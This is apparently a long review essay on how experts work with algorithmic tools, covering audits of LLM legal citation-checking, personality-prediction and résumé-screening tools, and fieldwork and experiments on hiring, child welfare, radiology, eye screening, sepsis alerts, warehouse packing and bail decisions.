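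In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, the best model, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55%. If both figures pool all the excerpts, about 41% of its flags were correct, so in a set of briefs with 100 errors it would catch about 84 and raise about 120 false alarms. All five models had trouble with subtler errors.

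OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, but a newer model is not necessarily better at this task. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented or false citations did not fall steadily, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

None of these tests covers everything a practising lawyer checks. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which graders would ask whether each authority supports the claim in the court, on the date and at the stage of the case in question. They would also look for omitted authorities, because a lawyer who relies on an answer that cites only sound cases can still lose a motion if it leaves out the one the other side will rely on.

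### Personality scores that change with the file format

Auditors can test a hiring tool without knowing who would have done the job well by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the score changes. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea et al., 2022) applies this method to Crystal and Humantic AI, two products that predict an applicant's personality from a résumé or an online profile.

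The audit required two kinds of stability. Suppose a tool scores five applicants for conscientiousness twice, once from a PDF and once from a plain text file with the same words. *Rank-order stability* means the applicants stay in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the two sets of scores. *Locational stability* means the scores as a group do not shift up or down.

| Applicant | Score from PDF | Score from text file |
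|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 61 |
| B | 75 | 78 |
| C | 68 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 58 |
| E | 55 | 66 |

The correlation between the PDF and text-file scores is 0.18. An employer who interviews the top two would meet A and B if everyone sent a PDF, but B and C if everyone sent a text file. If every text file had instead scored exactly ten points below its PDF, the correlation would be perfect, but B would still rank below C, 65 to 68, if B sent a text file and C sent a PDF.

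Crystal failed the rank-order test when the researchers changed only the file format. Humantic AI passed that test but failed when they embedded the address of the applicant's LinkedIn profile in the résumé. Once Humantic AI had linked an email address to a LinkedIn profile, the researchers could also change the score derived from that profile by submitting a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

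Both tools also gave unstable scores when the researchers compared LinkedIn results from different times. This is weaker evidence than the file format result, because people may have edited their profiles in between.

The makers of a personality test assume that a trait such as conscientiousness stays much the same from one day to the next, and certainly from one file to another. If the score changes but the trait does not, something else is affecting the score. In the standard theory of psychological testing, a score's *reliability* is its correlation with a second, equivalent measurement of the same people. The score's correlation with anything else, including job performance, cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. At a reliability of 0.90 the maximum is 0.95, but at 0.18 it is 0.42, even if performance depended only on the trait.

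A score can be stable without measuring the trait. For example, a tool that scored applicants by the number of letters in their surname would pass all of these tests.

### Models that favour their own résumés

Employers can now use general language models to compare résumés, and applicants use similar models to write them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) compared résumés written by the same model that screened them with otherwise equivalent ones written by people or other models, and found evidence that models favour résumés they wrote themselves.

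A model might rate the résumés it writes higher because they are clearer. Comparing models helps to test this. If model X simply writes better résumés than model Y, both models should rate X's higher. If each rates its own higher, better writing cannot explain both results.

Even a modest preference can have a large effect on a shortlist. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for a job and the ten with the highest scores get interviews. Half of the applicants used the employer's model to write their résumés. Scores vary for many reasons and follow a bell curve. If the matching style adds half a standard deviation to a score, those 50 applicants will take about seven of the ten places. The effect would be smaller if applicants differed widely in their qualifications, or if a recruiter read everyone's résumé afterwards.

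The result applies to the models tested in 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Self-preference could grow or shrink with each new version, so the finding may not hold for the models employers use now. An employer could easily check by having several models rewrite the same résumés without changing the facts, then comparing the scores.

The underlying problem is that the quality of the prose is used as a proxy for the ability to do the job, and it was always a rough one. A well-organized résumé took some care and skill to write, so an employer could learn a little from it about an applicant for an office job, but almost nothing about a welder. Once anyone can get polished prose from a chatbot in a minute, the employer learns less about either. A screening model that still rewards polish will pass over a good bookkeeper who wrote a plain résumé, and self-preference gives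 a further advantage to applicants who used the chatbot whose writing the model favors. Amazon's abandoned résumé scorer also responded to wording, but its bias came from past applicants' résumés, whereas this bias can arise without any hiring records.

### Why these audits are rare

Hiring scores are harder to check against outcomes than sepsis warnings. Hospitals record within days whether a patient developed sepsis, in the same database as the warning. An employer may need a year to learn whether a new recruit performs well, and it keeps that information in a private personnel file. It also has outcomes only for the people it hired, a problem known as selective labels. Those people tend to have similar, high scores, so even a useful score may show little relation to performance among them.

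Legal outcomes are hard to use in audits because a case may take years, most of the research behind it is confidential, and a client can lose despite perfect research. Auditors therefore grade the tools' answers instead, which requires expensive experts. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that the studies measure different tasks, so their results are hard to combine.

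Limited access also makes audits harder. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries, so Magesh and colleagues had to paste each question into a chat window. They also warn that audits run by vendors, including audits of hiring software, have missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness. An outsider can test a hiring product by submitting altered résumés, as Rhea and colleagues did, but finding out what recruiters do with the scores requires observation inside a company, such as the fieldwork on graduate recruitment at MultiCo.

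## Fieldwork on experts using the systems

Several research teams have spent months watching what recruiters, nurses and radiologists do with a system's output.

In *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) provide terms for describing what researchers find in this kind of fieldwork. They followed an English organization as it introduced a machine learning tool to help prevent falls among older people, observing the work for more than 100 hours and holding 53 interviews. They then reviewed 22 long-term studies of other tools and ran workshops with 15 practitioners. They list eleven ways a tool can clash with the work around it, three of which directly concern the practitioner's goal.

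*Mismatched objectives* occur when the user is trying to decide one thing and the tool predicts another. *Hidden predictors* are facts that the user relies on but the tool cannot observe, such as how a patient looks. A *decision point disconnect* occurs when the tool's output does not reach the person making the decision. In one emergency department, for instance, software compiled medical histories for doctors, who rarely received them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them.

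Earlier writers mostly blamed such problems on designers' oversimplified picture of the work or on the limits of the technology. Reinmund and colleagues also consider who has the authority to choose what the system predicts. Managers far from the point of care often make this choice early, for reasons such as saving money in the long run, and frontline staff then receive a tool designed for the managers' purposes. Staff can also create a mismatch themselves. At the English organization, they tried to choose services for a client by looking at which factors had most influenced the client's score, but services could not change those factors. A client's age, for example, may be an excellent predictor of falls, but no service can reduce it.

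The framework is provisional and draws partly on three of the studies below, those from Thailand, Allegheny County and Duke University. It is useful for sorting their findings, but its good fit with them is not independent evidence for it.

### A long-term score for an urgent decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on its child-protection hotline since 2016. The tool draws on the county's records on a family to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 20, how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Call screeners see the score when they recommend whether to send an investigator. The county investigates the highest-scoring cases by default, and a supervisor has to approve any exception.

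For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed the hotline's staff and observed them using the score. The screeners were mainly trying to judge whether a child was safe now. They knew the tool predicted something else, which was one reason they relied on it only some of the time.

Two invented calls illustrate the difference. In the first, a neighbour reports that a toddler is alone in a flat tonight. The family has never had contact with the county, so the county has almost no records on them, and the score is 4. In the second, a school reports that a teenager has missed a week of lessons. The county has ten years of records on the family, including two earlier investigations, and the score is 18. Both scores could accurately forecast the risk of removal within two years, but a screener with only one investigator available this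 evening should send them to the toddler.

The hotline tool also lacks relevant information, because its score does not reflect what the caller says, such as a mention of a custody dispute with the parent. The screeners had little information about how the tool calculated its scores, so they developed their own theories, for example that a long history with the agency raised a score whatever the new report contained.

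Staff also felt pressure from the organization over how they used the score, so their agreement with it is hard to interpret. A screener who accepts a high score may find it convincing or may just want to avoid asking for an exception.

The county had a reasonable case for its target. A screener who concentrates on the current call can miss neglect that builds up slowly and shows only across years of records. The county is responsible for a child's long-term welfare and immediate safety, and both matter equally. The problem is using one score, which staff read as "risk", for a decision that involves both immediate and long-term risk. Screeners explained in interviews with Kawakami and colleagues why they departed from the score, but only data on what later happened to the children could establish whether they were right to.

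### Graduates scored by their likeness to 40 employees

A hiring team can also have several goals, and may discover some of them only when a tool interferes with them. In *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) studied a multinational consumer goods company they call MultiCo. Each year more than 10,000 people applied for about 100 places on its European graduate programmes. The researchers spent 726 hours at the company between October 2018 and April 2019, attended 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and held 32 formal interviews.

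MultiCo's human resources (HR) team wanted a fairer hiring process, mainly meaning a less biased one. It already removed résumés from some selection events and challenged managers who rejected a candidate for poor "cultural fit" without explaining why. The managers knew they needed these checks. One told colleagues he had been "100% biased" about a candidate whose manner had put him off.

In 2017 the company tried software from a vendor (called NeuroYou in the study) that promised to remove such bias. The company used appraisals to identify 40 top-performing employees. These employees and more than 350 current candidates played short computer games designed to measure traits such as assertiveness and the ability to switch between tasks, and recorded answers to interview questions. An algorithm then scored each new applicant by how closely their traits matched those of the top performers,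 so a score of 95 meant a 95% match.

The practitioner wanted to hire people who would do well at MultiCo, and the proxy was similarity to 40 people whom MultiCo's managers had rated highly. Apart from any prejudice in those ratings, the proxy has two weaknesses. First, a trait helps predict success only if top performers have more or less of it than other employees. If 80% of both groups are patient, patience doesn't help predict who will succeed, but it still raises a candidate's score on a simple measure of similarity. Second, the vendor's software could assess more than 150 skills and traits. If 40 top performers were compared with other employees on 150 traits at the usual 5% significance threshold, about seven or eight traits would appear to matter by chance alone.

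The trial's one finding against the human assessors was that they tended to choose extraverted candidates, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The HR team took this as proof of bias and repeated it to managers at later selection events. Their interpretation is plausible, but it rests on the same 40 people and the same appraisals.

The software went live in summer 2018. Applicants played the games, then recorded a video interview, attended a day of exercises and met a panel of senior managers. Recruiters used the match score to decide who passed the first step. Initially, they rejected everyone below a fixed threshold so that all applicants faced the same standard.

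That rule soon conflicted with their duty to fill every vacancy. Suppose that 15% of each programme's applicants score at least 85%. For ten places, a programme with 2,000 applicants would have 300 people who met the threshold, but one with 60 applicants would have only nine, before anyone failed a later step or turned down an offer. MultiCo's recruiters kept a threshold of at least 85% for the popular management programme in Germany and were less strict with a supply programme in the United Kingdom. They also made exceptions for individuals who fell just short. The HR manager worried that these changes made the process unfair, and asked the company's data scientists for thresholds that would suit each programme but stay fixed for the whole recruitment season.

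Managers had more trouble with the scores, because the order of the steps let them correct only one kind of error. They could reject high-scoring candidates at the final panel, and did reject some with match scores of 92%, but they never met applicants whom the software had screened out. One sales manager wanted to hire his own intern, who had scored 30%. The manager was furious because the intern had already done the job well, though the intern himself said it was "kind of true" that he could not concentrate, as the software had apparently found. The HR team defended the need for consistency.

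Other managers feared that the company would end up "cloning people". Some responded by looking for qualities that the games did not measure. One said he checked whether candidates took the lead but also whether they let others speak. A manager who does this is compensating for a goal that the system's objective leaves out, because a company may want a varied group of trainees even if each candidate would score higher by resembling the same 40 employees.

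Applicants also found weaknesses. One who had received a low score opened a second account under another email address and scored highly. The HR team rejected him for cheating. But if a person's score can rise that much on a second attempt, the score partly measures practice or luck.

By spring 2019 the HR manager was asking whether the software worked at all. Some candidates with very high scores had failed the human assessments, and a candidate in Spain had received an offer despite a game score that would now have ruled him out. He was one of several applicants who had bypassed the algorithm by mistake. The manager in charge of the data scientists replied, "does the human assessment work?"

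Neither of them could prove the other wrong, because each was using one selection method to judge the other, and selective labels meant they had no job outcomes for the people they had rejected. The applicants who bypassed the algorithm were the only low scorers the company had a chance to hire and observe, but the data scientists thought they contaminated the data. A company could start to find out which method was failing if it deliberately hired a few low scorers each year and compared their later work with high scorers' work. It would also need a measure of performance that didn't depend on the managers who had chosen them.

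### How the developers brought expertise back in

Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman's later article, *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), draws on two years of fieldwork to describe how developers built a hiring system at a large international organization. The developers set out to keep hiring experts "out the loop" so that the system could find patterns the experts had missed. They went back and forth between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, and eventually settled with the experts on a practice that combined machine learning with that knowledge. The researchers attribute this to mutual learning, in which working closely with the technology made both groups reflect on how they knew what they knew.

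The 2019 and 2021 articles may not be about the same system. Van den Broek's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), describes a three-year study of one vendor and its main client. Umeå University's lecture announcement, *AI and fairness* (2023), describes three years in the HR department of one large international company. The authors, subject and dates all suggest a single field project, probably at MultiCo. However, the articles may deal with different stages or parts of the software, and the 2019 findings were preliminary. It is safest to count the two articles as evidence from one company.

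Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2025), in *Is There Fairness in AI?*, find that introducing AI into a large company's hiring crowded out other experts' ways of being fair and favoured the HR department's. HR's responsibility for fairness gave the software legitimacy, and the software's procedures strengthened HR's claim to that responsibility. This complicates the account of experts regaining their influence, but the two results are compatible. Developers may draw on experts' knowledge while they build a system, and the finished system may still favour the department that bought it when experts disagree.

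This fits Reinmund and colleagues' account of targets set by managers, although their framework covers health and social care, not hiring. MultiCo's HR team chose the top performers, the software's purpose and the threshold. The business managers, who would have to work with the new trainees, mostly learned about the software at selection events.

A less ambitious tool may suit recruiters better. VU Amsterdam, where the three researchers began this work, describes a project in which a complex algorithm for matching candidates to jobs failed because it did not fit the recruiters' workflow. A simpler tool that drew their attention to overlooked candidates succeeded. It left the recruiters' judgment in place and helped with a specific weakness in it. This brief teaching example gives no figures for how much either tool improved hiring.

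### Five radiology tools that disappointed their buyers

Radiologists who test a diagnostic tool can compare it with their own readings of the same scans. Lebovitz and colleagues watched a department do this at a large American hospital they call Urbanside. From January to November 2019 they followed 23 managers, most of whom still read scans every day or week. They observed 31 evaluation meetings, each one to two hours long, and held 22 interviews.

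The managers chose five tools with high reported accuracy and piloted each one on the hospital's own cases. All five did worse than the managers had expected.

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Label behind the reported figure | Standard in the hospital's pilot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.99 | Average reading of three children's radiologists | Average reading of two radiologists | Taken further |
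| Mammography | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mainly one radiologist's reading | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Laboratory result, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mainly one radiologist's reading | Unclear |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, by disease | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Agreement of two chest radiologists | Taken further |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, by region | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a specialist | Outlines by one senior specialist | Taken further |

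The figures are AUROCs except for the brain tumour tool, whose figures measure how well two outlines overlap. That tool's failure was obvious when the managers put its results on a screen, because it had marked irrelevant parts of the brain and, as one manager complained, "half the scalp".

The bone age tool's errors were harder to interpret. Doctors who treat growth disorders need to know how mature a child's skeleton is. A radiologist finds the picture in a medical atlas that most closely matches an X-ray of the child's hand. Radiologists use several atlases and methods, sometimes within one hospital, and the same radiologist may give a different answer for the same X-ray on another day.

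In a hypothetical case, two radiologists use different atlases to estimate bone age from the same hand X-ray. One estimates ten years and the other eleven, and the hospital records the average, ten and a half, as the label. If the AI tool being piloted answers eleven, it agrees exactly with one of the experts, but the pilot counts it as six months off. The label omits the atlases the radiologists used, the features they compared and any doubts they had, so nobody could tell from it whether the tool had misread the X-ray or learned a different method.

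One Urbanside manager suspected this and asked whether the algorithm had been "taught" differently from the hospital's staff. Another began to question the staff. She did not know how often two radiologists agreed, or how often one radiologist agreed with their own earlier reading, and concluded, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

The mammography tool had a better label, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer independently of anyone's reading of the image. Its developers reported an AUROC 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. But one of the managers found that the radiologists in the published work had judged each image without looking at the patient's earlier mammograms. The tool received only the current image, and the developers had wanted a like-for-like comparison. In practice, a radiologist always looks for change since the last scan, and Lebovitz and colleagues write that not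 doing so counts as malpractice.

Earlier mammograms were therefore a hidden predictor, which the study withheld from the human readers as well as the tool. Suppose a woman has a small dense patch that looks suspicious. If it was the same size four years ago, a radiologist who can see the old image will probably be reassured, but one who can't may call her back for tests. The study showed whether the tool or the radiologists read a single image better, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know whether it improves on radiologists who have the whole file.

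Lebovitz and colleagues describe these restricted readings as the mammography tool's labels, but their own summary table lists biopsies as the labels. The readings may have been used to calculate the human score that the tool exceeded. Their general point, that labels record experts' answers but not how experts reach them, fits the bone age tool much better than the mammography tool as its developers tested it.

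This applies again to the mammography tool in the hospital's own pilot, where the managers mostly checked the tool against one radiologist's opinion instead of biopsy results. They knew this was a weaker standard. Professional guidelines call for laboratory results or long-term follow-up, and one manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong. But such evidence is slow and expensive to collect. By the end of the pilot, the tool seemed wrong in many cases and the radiologist seemed wrong in many others, and there was no way to settle most of them.

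The poor pilot results therefore mean that the tools often disagreed with local experts, but patients would not necessarily have been worse off. The managers seem to have understood this, because they did not simply keep the tools that agreed with them most. They took the bone age and brain tumour tools further partly because their own methods for those tasks were so unreliable. The manager who had complained about the scalp called the existing way of measuring tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would be better.

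The chest X-ray tool was kept for a different reason. It would only sort the queue so that urgent patients came first, and a radiologist would still read every image. If it wrongly moved a healthy patient to the front, someone else would wait slightly longer. The tool counted an enlarged heart as abnormal, but in the pilot the managers relabelled it as normal, which changed the number of cases that jumped the queue. An enlarged heart is a real finding, but the managers were looking for patients who could not wait. Here the experts could state how the label differed from their goal, and correcting it took one decision.

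The radiologist had to draw boxes on two images of each suspicious area before the breast ultrasound tool produced a result. In the pilot, this appeared to slow diagnosis, although the department had hoped to save time. Managers objected that the tool assessed two cropped images and did not use clinical facts about the patient.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The Urbanside managers could reject a tool before it affected any patients, but nurses in Thailand had to make one work during busy screening days. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness without timely treatment. Google had developed a system that detects this damage in photographs with accuracy close to a specialist's. It was meant to give results within minutes to patients who might otherwise wait weeks for an eye doctor to review their photographs.

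Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in two Thai provinces between November 2018 and August 2019. The system rejected about a fifth of the roughly 1,800 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Its developers had set a high standard for image quality so that the system would give no answer rather than a doubtful one.

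Many photographs fell short of that standard because the rooms were too bright. A good photograph of the retina requires a wide pupil, and pupils widen in the dark, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. Reinmund and colleagues class this as a separate challenge, *poor environmental conditions*, because the workplace degrades the data before the model receives them. The system also needed an internet connection to process the images, and slow connections held up the queue.

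Nurses retook photographs, sometimes more than once, while other patients waited. They were especially frustrated when the system rejected an image they thought they could read themselves. A nurse may still see obvious damage in the middle of an image when one corner is blurred.

Under the original procedure, a rejected image led to a referral to an eye specialist, even if nobody had seen any sign of disease. This was medically cautious, but a poor photograph could then mean a long journey to a hospital and a day without pay for the patient. Some nurses foresaw this and discouraged patients from taking part in the study of the system.

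The developers wanted the system to avoid wrong answers about the images it accepted. The nurses also wanted to get through the day's queue and spare patients pointless journeys. Suppose 100 patients come for screening and the system rejects the images of 20, two of whom have damage that needs treatment. The system could be right about the other 80 and still send 18 people to hospital unnecessarily. Its accuracy, measured only on the images it accepted, would be 100%.

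The nurses' complaint could be addressed without retraining the model. Google later changed the procedure so that a specialist would review rejected images together with the patient's records, instead of automatically sending all of those patients to hospital. This reduces unnecessary journeys but brings back some of the work that the system was meant to save. Beede and colleagues' observations do not establish how many of the rejected images a nurse could have read correctly. A nurse who feels sure about a blurred photograph may be wrong, and a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight.

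### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

In 2018 the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Many hospitals send the Epic model's alerts straight to the staff treating the patient, but Sepsis Watch displayed its results to a separate group, the rapid response nurses. They monitored the scores on a tablet and telephoned the emergency doctor when a patient seemed to be at high risk. The nurses were part of the plan from the start, though it left much of their work undefined.

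In *Repairing Innovation*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Elish and Watkins examined how this arrangement worked. It spared busy doctors from watching another screen, but it also created an awkward new task. A nurse in another part of the hospital had to phone a doctor who was standing near the patient and raise a diagnosis that the doctor might already have considered or dismissed. The nurse usually ranked below the doctor and could not fully explain why the score was high.

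The nurses developed ways to make these calls useful. They read the patient's chart first so they could discuss the case and not just repeat a score. They learned when a doctor was likely to be too busy to listen, and how to phrase a warning so it didn't sound like a criticism. Elish and Watkins call this *repair work* because it repaired the hospital's routines where the new technology had disrupted them. Anyone who looked only at the software would have missed much of this work.

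In Reinmund and colleagues' terms, the nurses prevented a decision point disconnect by passing the warning on to the person who could order treatment. But the tool also disrupted the existing workflow. Reinmund and colleagues note that it removed the need for some of the face-to-face contact through which staff had diagnosed sepsis. Two people at a bedside can both see that a patient is confused or grey, but when they talk by telephone, one of them has only the record.

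As in the MetroHealth trial, the software cannot be judged apart from the staff who work with it. Elish and Watkins explain how the staff made the warnings usable, not whether they saved lives.

### Whose judgment was better

None of these researchers measured whether the experts made better decisions than the systems. In most of the workplaces, watching for longer would not have made this possible, because outcomes take years to appear or, for rejected job candidates, never appear.

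Experts' explanations also deserve some caution. MultiCo's managers gave good reasons for trusting their own assessments, but some of them admitted that they had judged candidates on appearance. A screener may sincerely cite a caller's tone of voice as evidence of danger when the two are unrelated. Fieldwork can identify a hidden cue that people use, but a researcher then has to test whether it predicts anything.

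The fieldwork covers only two American hospitals, one company, one county and 11 clinics in one country. These organizations had to agree to let researchers in, so they may have been unusually open about their problems or unusually troubled by them. All of the fieldwork is also several years old. Newer models may read blurred photographs better or give fuller explanations, but a better model would not darken a clinic's rooms or give a hotline screener a score for immediate danger.

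Observation has one great advantage over usage records, which can suggest the opposite of what is happening. Lebovitz and colleagues describe a study by Pachidi and colleagues (2021) of sales staff whose company introduced a predictive tool. The staff kept selling in their own way and used the tool only for show. This use generated data that helped train the model and made it look successful, and the company eventually laid off the entire sales team.

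## Experiments on overrides

To find out whether experts were right to depart from a system's advice, researchers need outcomes, and someone has to choose which outcomes count.

An override has three possible explanations. The expert may have *better information* about the outcome the system predicts. The expert may have *a different goal*, and knowingly accept a worse result on the system's measure to achieve it. Or the expert may have made *an error*, for example through prejudice or overconfidence. Suppose the route planner sends a van along the high street and the driver takes the ring road. The depot's log would look the same whether the driver had heard about a burst water main on the high street, knew the high street was quicker but wanted to reach a customer who had already missed two deliveries, or wrongly believed the ring road was faster.

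If the depot then compares driving times, it will learn that the driver was right about the water main. But it will count the other two detours as equally bad, although one driver spent six minutes on purpose and the other wasted them. Researchers face this problem whenever they judge overrides by the system's own proxy, which is often the only outcome on record. An expert who regularly beats the system on that proxy must know something useful. A worse result is harder to interpret, because the expert may have been wrong or may have been trying to achieve something the proxy leaves out.

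### Recruiters who overruled a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for the same low-skilled service job, something like data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality, and an algorithm used the answers to rate 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

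The test contained useful information. The firms introduced it in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Testing lengthened the time workers stayed in the job by just over 25%, or by about 14% when the analysis included only those who had already left. Longer stays matter to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after paid training that could last from a week to a couple of months.

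The researchers counted an *exception* for every pair of applicants in which a recruiter hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. If five green and three yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the recruiter hires two greens and one yellow, three greens are passed over for the yellow, which makes three exceptions. Hiring all three yellows would have passed over five greens each time, making 15 exceptions, the maximum possible. The recruiter's exception rate is therefore three out of 15, or 20%. The average rate in the study was 22%, with large differences between recruiters.

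To interpret these exceptions, Hoffman and colleagues used a simple model in which a recruiter's satisfaction with a hire is

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that attracts the recruiter to the applicant, and *k* is the weight the recruiter gives to *b*. Recruiters also learn something about *a* that the test misses, for instance from an interview. If *k* is zero, a recruiter makes exceptions only because of this information, so recruiters who make more exceptions should hire better workers. If they hire worse ones, *b* must be influencing their choices.

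Recruiters who made more exceptions to the system's recommendations ended up with worse hires. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers they hired stayed for about 6% less time, even after the researchers accounted for location and the mix of applicants. They estimated that a firm whose recruiters rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep workers about 15% longer than a firm whose recruiters often did (the 90th).

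The firms' data did not include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly seem to have overruled the test. But the result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. They also compared workers hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same recruiter passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison cannot include people the firm never hired, who may have been weaker.

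Whether the recruiters were wrong depends on whether they were trying to hire people who would stay. The model does not show what they were aiming for, because *b* covers both prejudice and honest mistakes, and could equally cover a sensible aim that the firm had never written down. A recruiter might choose a red applicant who could start on Monday, or one who seemed patient with angry callers. The vendor advertised its test as a way to reduce turnover, so judging recruiters by turnover favours the test.

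Hoffman and colleagues could check one alternative goal, because six of the firms recorded output per hour, for a total of 62,427 workers. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired very slightly slower workers, though the difference could be due to chance. This makes it unlikely that recruiters were trading length of service for speed, but it does not rule out gains in accuracy, attendance or customer satisfaction. Still, employees worked alone on one simple task, which leaves less room for hidden goals than most jobs do. The researchers warn that a manager's private information may be more valuable in skilled work. These recruiters rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their own mistakes.

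### An AI interviewer that left the decision to people

A firm can also divide the work so that the system gathers information and people make the decision. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested this arrangement with a recruitment company. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardized test and decided whom to hire.

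Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), citing the paper's abstract, reports that AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. These increases are measured across all applicants. Since the numbers who started and who lasted a month rose by almost the same proportion, a new worker was about as likely to last a month after either kind of interview. The company therefore hired more people from the same pool with no obvious loss of quality. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* adds that the groups did not differ significantly in how many workers the employers dismissed.

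The likely reason is that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews*. However, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI's interviews and that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes.

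The recruiters did not have to state everything they wanted in an employee, because they could still apply unwritten criteria when they read or listened to the interviews. That may be why the system succeeded, but the experiment did not test this explanation, because the AI did not choose whom to hire in any group. The recruiters' mistaken forecast is also a reason to be cautious about expert opinion, since they knew their own work well but misjudged which part of it a machine could take over.

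### Packers who reached for a bigger box

In the warehouses of the Alibaba Group, a Chinese online retailer, packers get instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. The algorithm is designed to fill each box as completely as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures increased packing time.

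They attribute the departures to two mechanisms. In an *information deviation*, the packer has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a padded coat will squash into a smaller box than its listed dimensions suggest. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly. If seven items fit into the prescribed box in only one arrangement, for instance, the packer may try a few arrangements, give up and fetch a larger box.

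In an information deviation, the packer clearly has information the algorithm lacks, but a complexity deviation may be an error or reflect a different goal. The packer may fail to find the arrangement, or may be able to find it but think that saving a little cardboard isn't worth two minutes of work. In the second case, the packer is weighing time against space, and the algorithm's objective didn't include time.

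Sun and colleagues improved the system without needing to know which of these was happening. They used machine learning to predict which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box, and a revised algorithm adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

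That saves four and a half seconds on a package that takes 100 seconds to pack, and only the targeted packages benefit. Larger boxes also use more cardboard and take up more room in a van, so the total saving depends on what Alibaba pays for packing time, cardboard and van space. But the experiment establishes that the original instructions were not the best ones for the packers. An instruction that is optimal on paper can take longer to carry out than a slightly looser one that packers will follow at the first attempt.

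The packing study also shows that overrides can be useful evidence even when they slow the work. A manager looking only at the average time might have told the packers to stop switching. But the researchers used the switches to identify the packages for which the instructions were too demanding, and so knew what to change.

### Merchants who knew the new products better

Experts' overrides can also help in some cases even when they do harm overall. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing.

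A plausible explanation for the difference is that merchants have better information about new parts. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, but a merchant may know that a popular car is about to come out of warranty, so its owners will soon start buying parts from independent shops. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales record already reflects most of what a merchant knows.

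In a hypothetical example, growing products earn 20% of a retailer's profit. Overrides raise profit on those products by 10% and lower it on everything else by 10%, so total profit falls by 6%. Banning overrides would recover the loss, but allowing them only for growing products would raise total profit 2% above its level without overrides. A company that calculated only the average effect would miss this better policy.

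Profit is harder to dispute as a measure here than length of service was for the recruiters, because a shop's merchants are there to make money for it. But it can still miss some benefits. A merchant may stock a slow-selling brake part so that garages know the shop will always have it, and this may later increase sales of other parts.

### Bail judges with one legal goal

Bail decisions offer a cleaner test because the law limits judges to one aim. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges were supposed to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain, and 18% overall.

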